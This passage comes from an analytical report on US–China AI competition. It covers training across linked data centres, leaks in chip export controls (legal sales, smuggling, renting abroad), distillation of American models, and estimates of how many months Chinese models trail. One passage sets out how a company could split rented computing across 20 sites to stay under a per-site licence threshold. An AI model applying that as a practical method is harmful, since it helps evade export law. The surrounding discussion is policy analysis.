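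Google's experiment is encouraging for China, but Chinese developers would face a harder task. Both types of chip in the experiment came from one company and ran under one software system. A Chinese team would have to make Nvidia's and Huawei's software produce nearly the same results from the same model. It would also have to balance much larger differences in speed, perhaps by putting more of the slower chips in a group. Each group would need enough memory for a full copy of the model, so very small groups would not work.

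### Forecasts about the barrier

Most forecasts about distributed training concern the open internet rather than a national network. In *Part III* of a study on building verification into AI chips, published in April, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expected that people would still be able to get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but that this would probably not stop governments from regulating the most powerful models. Three months later, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warned that new algorithms might allow large-scale training on chips in different places connected by slower links. It distinguished large companies that connect their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet with no central control.

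In the most detailed forecast, from December 2025, Epoch AI found that slow connections would probably not prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, but that organisers were unlikely to gather enough chips before 2030. The largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest ordinary ones. The computing power of internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the rates would continue. Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, could at its peak have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice as many as LongCat needed. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could carry out about 3 × 10²⁷.

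This forecast has little bearing on China, whose government and large companies don't depend on volunteers or home connections. They can lay fibre between data centres, as Google and Microsoft have done. Training across data centres was already possible for organisations with such resources when Google trained Gemini that way in 2023, although nobody outside the largest companies had much experience with it.

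Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread out only when they needed more. They may be starting to spread out at a smaller scale. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that these limits were already pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. As linking data centres becomes routine engineering for American companies, Chinese developers should find it easier to copy.

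### Which controls this weakens

Joining chips makes export limits on the speed of each chip less effective, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output provides less computing capacity than one American data centre, Colossus 2, even before any losses from joining. Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory therefore keep their full effect, and matter more, because they limit how many chips China can join.

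Joining sites lets a developer do a larger single training run. If eight sites have 10,000 chips each, a run on one site can use at most 10,000. With DiLoCo, the developer could use all 80,000. After losing a third of their computing power, they would do the work of about 53,000 chips in one place. But those chips would then be unavailable for other training or for serving users.

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is easier to get around, because its threshold applies to each data centre separately. A Chinese company could rent the equivalent of 760 H100s in each of 20 data centres, about 15,000 in total, without any of them passing the threshold. At 30 per cent utilisation, and allowing for the extra computing that Epoch AI's extrapolation implies for 20 sites, a run of LongCat's size would take about 46 days. The company would have to find 20 operators willing to rent to it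 and keep their sites working together. The Bureau of Industry and Security could close the gap by adding up everything that one customer rents.

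## Access to American chips and models despite the controls

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are both very large Chinese models, but only LongCat provides much evidence about Chinese chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for developing K3. When a Chinese developer catches up, its success counts against the premise that China cannot soon replace the withheld chips only if it used Chinese hardware. If it used American technology, its success shows that the controls leak. Washington can try to fix leaks through enforcement, but enforcement does not help against good chips made in China.

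DeepSeek built R1 using H800s that Nvidia had sold legally. R1 was therefore evidence about a loophole in the 2022 rule and about DeepSeek's engineers, but it provided very little evidence about Huawei.

### Chips that Nvidia sold legally

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips on the A100 and H100. The new versions did arithmetic as fast as the originals. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. An A800 has about a third of an H100's rated speed, so these orders were equivalent in rated speed to about 32,000 H100s, not counting orders for the H800.

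Sales stopped after the October 2023 revision, but the chips already sold kept working. Their importance fades as the world's stock of AI computing power grows, by Epoch AI's estimate 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a batch that made up 10 per cent of the stock in late 2023 would make up about 0.3 per cent three years later.

The H20 came next, and SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship about a million of them in 2024. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so a million count as 150,000 H100-equivalents. That understates their value for inference, which also depends on memory, and the American threshold measured only arithmetic. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's and as much as that of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A million H20s may therefore be worth about as much for inference as a million 950DTs, three times as many as Huawei should make in 2026.

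The 600,000 H200s that Beijing has kept in Hong Kong would be a much larger addition. Each counts as one H100, so they equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. If Beijing released them, China's computing power would jump without any progress at Huawei or SMIC. The licence terms in the Federal Register require buyers to screen their customers to prevent barred companies from using the chips remotely.

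### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is also investigating. The testimony confirms that the smuggling route exists but does not show how large it is.

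Individual cases give some idea of the scale. CSIS describes three men who allegedly used a company called Luxuriate Your Life to buy $390 million worth of Dell and Supermicro servers containing banned Nvidia chips. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore charged the men with deceiving the sellers. If a server with eight H100-class chips cost $300,000, the money would have bought about 10,400 chips. Their nominal computing power would be more than half that of the cluster on which Meituan trained LongCat.

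The Information reported a much larger figure, claiming in a headline that Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At the same assumed price, that would be about 190,000 chips. The total could include chips that stayed in South-East Asia and served Chinese customers there, which American rules allowed at the time, so it is a poor estimate of smuggling.

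In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known overall estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because analysts have to rely on court cases, traders' claims and odd sales patterns, and CSIS notes that the known cases were discovered by chance.

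Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power. Huawei's output for 2025 and 2026 together is at most about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This suggests that all the Nvidia chips in China, legal and smuggled, provide no more than roughly that much computing power, unless many smuggled chips went uncounted. That limit is about 7 per cent of what Nvidia makes in a year.

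Smuggling on this scale cannot supply a national industry, but a single model needs far fewer chips. If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, they would have seven times the rated power of Meituan's cluster. A small amount of smuggling can therefore supply the chips for one excellent model, so the origin of those chips matters when people cite the model as evidence.

### Chips rented abroad

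Chinese developers could use American chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power through the cloud. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but could rent them from someone else.

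In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers did this. In one reported case, the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

A company of Moonshot's size can afford to rent chips. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could complete a K3-scale training run in about five days, which is 6 million chip-hours. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a recent B300 price of $7.19 per hour, so the run would cost about $43 million. The final run may be a fifth or less of the whole effort, so the full programme might cost over $200 million.

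No public estimate covers all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rental price is weak evidence of how much they rent. It had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, and Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. If the rule caused the fall, Chinese customers were a significant but not dominant part of this market.

The November 2026 rule allows about 760 H100s without a licence. At 30 per cent utilisation, these would take about three years to complete K3's final training run, so the limit is low enough to stop a frontier developer from training at any one site.

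Splitting the work among many sites may not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit at each of 20 sites but joined them for one training run would probably exceed it. A company could still argue that sites are not linked if they have unrelated owners and rarely exchange data, as low-communication training permits. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up sites to be a main subject of the comments.

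Enforcement will be harder for chips that are already abroad. The rule requires a licence for exports and transfers of chips, including a later change in how a data centre uses them. A data centre that already exceeds the threshold and misses the deadline for a licence may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less serious for one content to rent out the chips it has.

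### Distillation of American models

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of American computing power without any American chips. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computing time mostly in post-training, where a model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error may make dozens of attempts for each success. A developer that copies a successful answer needs the computing time for only one attempt.

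Records of the model's reasoning are even more useful, because they show the steps as well as the result. American companies therefore often hide those steps. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract them (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

In September 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.13 per cent of the text on which Meituan trained LongCat. But post-training uses far less data than pre-training, so 23 million good examples could improve a model substantially. The figure comes from a competitor's accusation, however, and Moonshot may have used only some of the exchanges for training.

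Distillation cannot fully replace chips, because the developer still needs a strong pre-trained model of its own and enough chips to serve its users. The copied answers also reflect what the teacher model can already do, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

It is mainly up to the companies to stop their models from being copied. Export controls on chips do not stop a foreign customer from buying a model's answers, and the November rule removed the Biden administration's control on model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that this had slowed its work. Moonshot responded by turning to models from Google and Meta. Safeguards at two companies are much less effective when other companies offer models that are nearly as good and easier to copy.

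The published figures for the different routes are hard to add up, because they cover different years and measure different things.

| Route | Best public figure | Rough size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A800, sold legally | About 100,000 ordered for 2023 | 32,000 |
| H20, sold legally | About 1 million in 2024 | 150,000, but more for inference |
| H200, licensed | About 600,000 held in Hong Kong | 600,000, if Beijing releases them |
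| Smuggled chips | About 140,000 in 2024, with a very wide range | Up to 140,000 if none was faster than an H100 |
| Rented chips abroad | No public total | Unknown |
| Distillation | More than 23 million exchanges tied to Moonshot | Not comparable |

### The delays of November 2026

Two of these routes narrowed at almost the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown by the government and American AI companies on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. If Chinese developers depend on these routes, their progress should slow.

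Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. The model has about 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could delay both until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

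Moonshot expects a larger effect. It usually releases a major model every six months, and people familiar with the matter said this could stretch to twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. If the interval depended only on computing power, a doubling would imply that at least half of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. The share could be smaller, because K4 may need more computing power than K3 and losing distillation would also slow the work.

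These reports are only partial evidence. All the sources are unnamed, and people inside a company may prefer to blame Washington for a delay with ordinary technical causes. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is also a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened. The company has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

The chip rule took effect only on 19 November and gives existing services until mid-February, so it is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November target, unless operators withdrew capacity in advance. Distillation safeguards are so far the more plausible explanation, and any large effect of the chip rule should appear only in 2027.

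Z.AI has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips, but the source still expected the American rule to delay its model. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large. If the claim holds in use, better design has made up for some of the missing computing power, which would weaken the case for controls in a different way from a better Chinese chip.

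### What 2027 could show

Moonshot trains its models on chips rented abroad, while Meituan has shown that it can train on Chinese chips at home. The clearest sign of dependence on foreign chips would be Moonshot's releases slowing to one a year after February while Meituan's do not, since the loss of rented chips would then be the likely cause. If both slow down, a better explanation would be distillation safeguards, or a memory shortage that also holds back Huawei. Slower releases would show that developers are constrained only if Chinese models also fall further behind American ones, since a developer may choose to release fewer, larger models.

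Even an impressive launch of Moonshot's K4 early in 2027 would be weak evidence of independence, because the company could finish much of the training on rented chips before the February deadline. A model begun after the deadline would be better evidence, provided that its developer trained it on Chinese chips, kept to its usual schedule and fell no further behind the American leaders. DeepSeek's V5 could meet these conditions if the company completes pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence would be stronger still if those chips contained no stockpiled foreign memory or dies, because Huawei could then make more of them.

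Several events could invalidate the test. The US government might grant many licences or raise the threshold after the comment period, the Chinese government might release the H200s, or Moonshot might find enough computing power in Europe. In each case, Chinese developers could keep up their pace while still depending on American chips as much as before.

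## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, so most of the hardware lag does not carry over to the models. Leaderboard results have ranged from near-parity to a wide American lead, partly because a gap in points or per cent can shrink while the lag in months stays the same or grows.

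### From 2023 to early 2026

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. A statistical program estimates each model's ability, each test's difficulty, and how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale. American developers made every model that led the index between 2023 and January 2026. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

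Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is a typical case. It scores 145 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April 2025, so Moonshot was almost seven months behind.

The American government published its first comparison in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. In December CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi solved 40 per cent of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, against 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. It was slightly ahead on one set of school competition maths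 problems, with 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8. CAISI did not convert either result into a lag in months.

Stanford University's yearly AI Index gave a very different picture in April 2026. It described the gap as "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported, because models from both countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent. Earlier editions of the index took this comparison from Arena, a website that rates models by having people choose the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 figure also comes from Arena, and the leader's rating was about 1,500, the lead was about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 per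 cent without changing any of the predictions.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

On 1 May, two weeks after the Stanford figure appeared in the press, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method, like Epoch AI's, comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

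p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between them into a probability of success. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI estimated θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

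CAISI rates models' abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task 93 per cent of the time if V4 solves it half the time, but only 99.8 per cent of the time if V4 already solves it 97 per cent of the time. Easy tests therefore hide most of the difference, as CAISI's nine benchmarks for V4 show.

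| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | None given | 46% |
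| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 92% | 96% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 roughly matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Estimates of V4's lag therefore range from two months to eight mostly because they come from different sets of tests.

### Objections to CAISI's method

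CAISI could have picked tests that make Chinese models look bad, just as DeepSeek could have picked flattering ones. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, but the choice still matters because three of the nine tests account for most of V4's deficit. One of those three is the only test used for the cyber security score, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result on it from a sample of the tasks.

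Outsiders can't check a private test like PortBench, but developers can't train their models on its questions. DeepSeek's V4 scored 74 per cent on the public software test and 44 per cent on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell about as far, from 73 to 41 per cent, so V4's drop is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public test. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models better.

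The formula reduces each model to a single number, although a model can be excellent at maths and poor at hacking. It also assumes that every task distinguishes equally well between strong and weak models. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch AI's index allows tasks to differ in how well they distinguish between models and still gives a similar average lag, so this simplification probably has little effect on the estimate.

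Results also depend on the test set-up. CAISI gives every model the same basic agent software and the same limit on text, which makes the comparison fair but may not bring out each model's best performance. For a later test, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for maths; scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to rule out technical mistakes.

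CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its first DeepSeek report to announce that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later findings fit that message less well. It found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and in its next full assessment of a Chinese model it found a shorter lag.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cyber security to Opus 4.6, then four months old. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may partly reflect a change of tests, because the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest subjects.

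Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the reaction was much stronger. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, whereas some experts had put it at three years or more in 2022. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, about the same as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) also ranked the model second on a private test of office work, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

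In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 trailed American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI, using a provisional ECI score of 155.5. Each range comes from comparing K3 with the American models scoring just above and just below it. Lines fitted to several years of releases gave longer lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively.

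Artificial Analysis sets its test weights by hand and gave 58 per cent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is very good. The ECI score also included FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 considers the ECI a better measure of general ability and Artificial Analysis' index a better guide to everyday usefulness. The longer lag is probably more relevant to export controls, since officials worry about the hardest tasks a model can do.

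Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trails the best American models in cyber security. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centres had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared some Chinese progress to that of schools that teach pupils to pass tests.

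### October to December 2026

The percentage gap kept shrinking into the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 per cent on average over the year before June, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

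Two months later, Artificial Analysis' ranking suggested the opposite. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported on 8 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had grown from 4 points in January to 18, or 28 per cent of the leader's score.

Some of this change comes from the index. Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version in which private questions carry 60 per cent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 per cent. K3's score of 57 in July and M4's 47 in December are therefore on different scales, and the lower score does not mean that Chinese models got worse. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. The new version probably can't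 explain that growth. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of 11 to 12 points for Moonshot's October model, which is consistent with Huxiu's earlier figure of 12.

The change is harder to see when the gap is measured in months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip software and the clampdown on distillation. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag in cyber security had "broadly held" since July. The institute measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones, and it put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven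 months in July 2026. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. EconoTimes reports that the same Kimi model reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on the Progress Index, a measure of general ability.

| Chinese model | Released | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 7 months |
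| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01 | General ability (ECI) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01 | Everyday usefulness | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber security | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | EconoTimes | General ability (Progress Index) | About 3 months |

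Chinese developers clearly gained ground between April and July. The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by only about three months in general capability, but that figure comes from a different index than the one used for K3, and the gap in points on Artificial Analysis' index grew in the autumn.

### Why points and months can disagree

As with chips, when the leader improves faster, the performance gap grows even if the lag in time stays the same. A follower six months behind trails by 6 points if the leader gains one point a month, and by 18 if it gains three. Near the top of a test, a small gap in points can mean a long lag. If the leader took a year to climb from 95 to 98 per cent, a follower now at 95 trails by 3 points but is a year behind.

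Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gain of 8 points would normally take about seven months. The measured lag was only four months because the leading developers had gained those points unusually fast.

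The size of the lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The usual figure is how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current level. A forward-looking figure is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level, which requires a forecast. scaling01 estimated that they would match the overall ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release in April 2026. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in cyber security in October, which is faster than this forecast if Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview.

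Mythos Preview also illustrates how models that the public can't use affect the measured gap. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, and its own staff had been using it since 24 February, six weeks before that release. Including such a model widens the gap in points because it raises the best American score. It changes the backward-looking lag only if it was the first American model to pass the Chinese model's level. On the ECI, a publicly available American model had already passed K3's level about four months before K3 came out, so scaling01's estimate is the same with or without Mythos Preview.

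American companies can thus make China appear to catch up by holding models back, or to fall behind by releasing several at once. scaling01 suspected that they were holding models back in July. A rush of American releases may explain part of the jump from 12 to 18 points that followed it. Counting from the day a company finishes a model would avoid the problem, but outsiders rarely know that date, and Chinese companies also hold models back for a while.

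### Why the models are closer than the chips

Kimi K3's final training run probably took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, if Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. K3 was therefore more than three years behind in training computation but only about five months behind in ability. The comparison leaves out post-training, which has become more important since GPT-4, but that could hardly account for the whole difference between the two gaps.

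The biggest reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth as much computation as GPT-4 and scored 19 points higher on the ECI. Its lead came from better methods and data, and many of the methods are public. Chinese developers can also distill American models and rent American chips abroad, which shortens the lag without any progress in China's own hardware.

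Better methods can shorten the lag that a gap in computing power creates. America has seven times China's AI computing power, a lead of 2.8 doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every seven months. If better methods also halve the computation needed for a given ability every nine months, as they did in image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the leader's effective computing power doubles every four months and the lag falls to 11 months. If methods improve twice as fast, the lag falls below eight months, close to what Epoch AI and CAISI measured. This rough calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn of each improvement immediately and that both countries use the same share of their chips for training.

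Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, save more computation than memory. Training K3 takes about a twenty-seventh of the computation it would need if every token used all 2.8 trillion parameters, but the chips still have to store every parameter. American developers can build sparse models too, so sparsity helps explain why China can train large models at all, but not why it would catch up.

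A country short of chips can also give a large share of them to a few developers. At 30 per cent utilisation, about 9,400 H100s could complete K3's final training run in 90 days. That many H100s would equal about 1 per cent of the computing power that Huawei should produce in 2026. The full programme, including experiments, might need only five or ten times as much. The shortage therefore limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve much more than it limits the size of a single model.

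There is little sign, however, that China has concentrated its chips more than the United States has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has over 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, far more than the sevenfold ratio between the countries. A ratio of 36 would put DeepSeek 20 months behind by the calculation above, if methods improve at the slower rate. CAISI put the gap at eight months, which suggests that the American company spends much of its extra capacity on serving customers and on other projects, or that DeepSeek uses its chips very well.

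### Efficiency gains help the leader too

It may seem that if good models need ever less computation, the advantage of having more chips must disappear. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that it need not. They describe training as two conversions:

operations = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(operations)

Performance can be written as f_a(f_h(money)), where f_h depends on the price and speed of hardware and f_a on the quality of the methods. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware performance for a given price doubles every two years and the efficiency of methods doubles every nine months, so the cost of a fixed ability falls about 13-fold in two years.

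In this account, better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets all developers, including the richest, get more ability from a given budget. Suppose that only a company with $1 billion can train a model to do some task. A few years later a company with $100 million can do it too, but by then the first company has used the same improvements to build something better, so it is still ahead.

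Export controls on chips mainly affect f_h, because they make each operation more expensive for Chinese developers. They have little effect on f_a as long as methods spread across borders.

Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because the leader runs out of room to improve and others catch up. The lead can also shrink when leaders publish their parameters, which lets others skip the cost of training. But it grows if the largest developers increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best methods secret. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also raised the possibility that AI would become good enough to speed up AI research, which would most benefit the developers with the best models and the most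 chips.

### The account and the record of 2025 and 2026

Access has widened as the account predicts. DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level about eight months after OpenAI, and between November 2025 and December 2026 Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax each had the best Chinese model on at least one of these measures. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had listed near-frontier performance among the reasons American companies use Chinese models, though it attributed much of that performance to capabilities extracted from American models.

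American models also stayed ahead on every broad index that measures the gap in months, even though Chinese models improved quickly. Most of the near-ties are where Pilz and colleagues would expect them, on tests that leave little room to improve. For example, every model scored 90 per cent or more on the maths tests in CAISI's evaluation of V4. Stanford's finding that the lead changed hands fits less well, unless human voters struggle to tell two very good answers apart, which would also limit the gap that can be measured.

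Some American models cost less to run than Chinese ones, although cheap Chinese models had seemed to show that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. In July, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that Chinese developers were building comparable models for a tenth of the cost. But Artificial Analysis found that the Chinese model K3 cost more to run on office tasks than the American Opus 4.8, and took almost an hour per task. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about $1 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5. American developers had made their models cheaper as well as better, which is an example of the performance effect.

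However, more chips do not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 still scored 147, three points below GPT-5. Computing power limits what a developer can do, but a well-run Chinese company can do better than an American one that has more computing power and uses it poorly.

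The American lead, measured in months, has not yet grown, despite the prediction that larger budgets and secret methods will widen it. The lag was shorter in July 2026 than its average since 2023, although American developers had far more chips throughout. Distillation and rented chips may have hidden a growing difference between what the two countries could do on their own. If so, the lag should lengthen in 2027 as distilling models and renting chips become harder.

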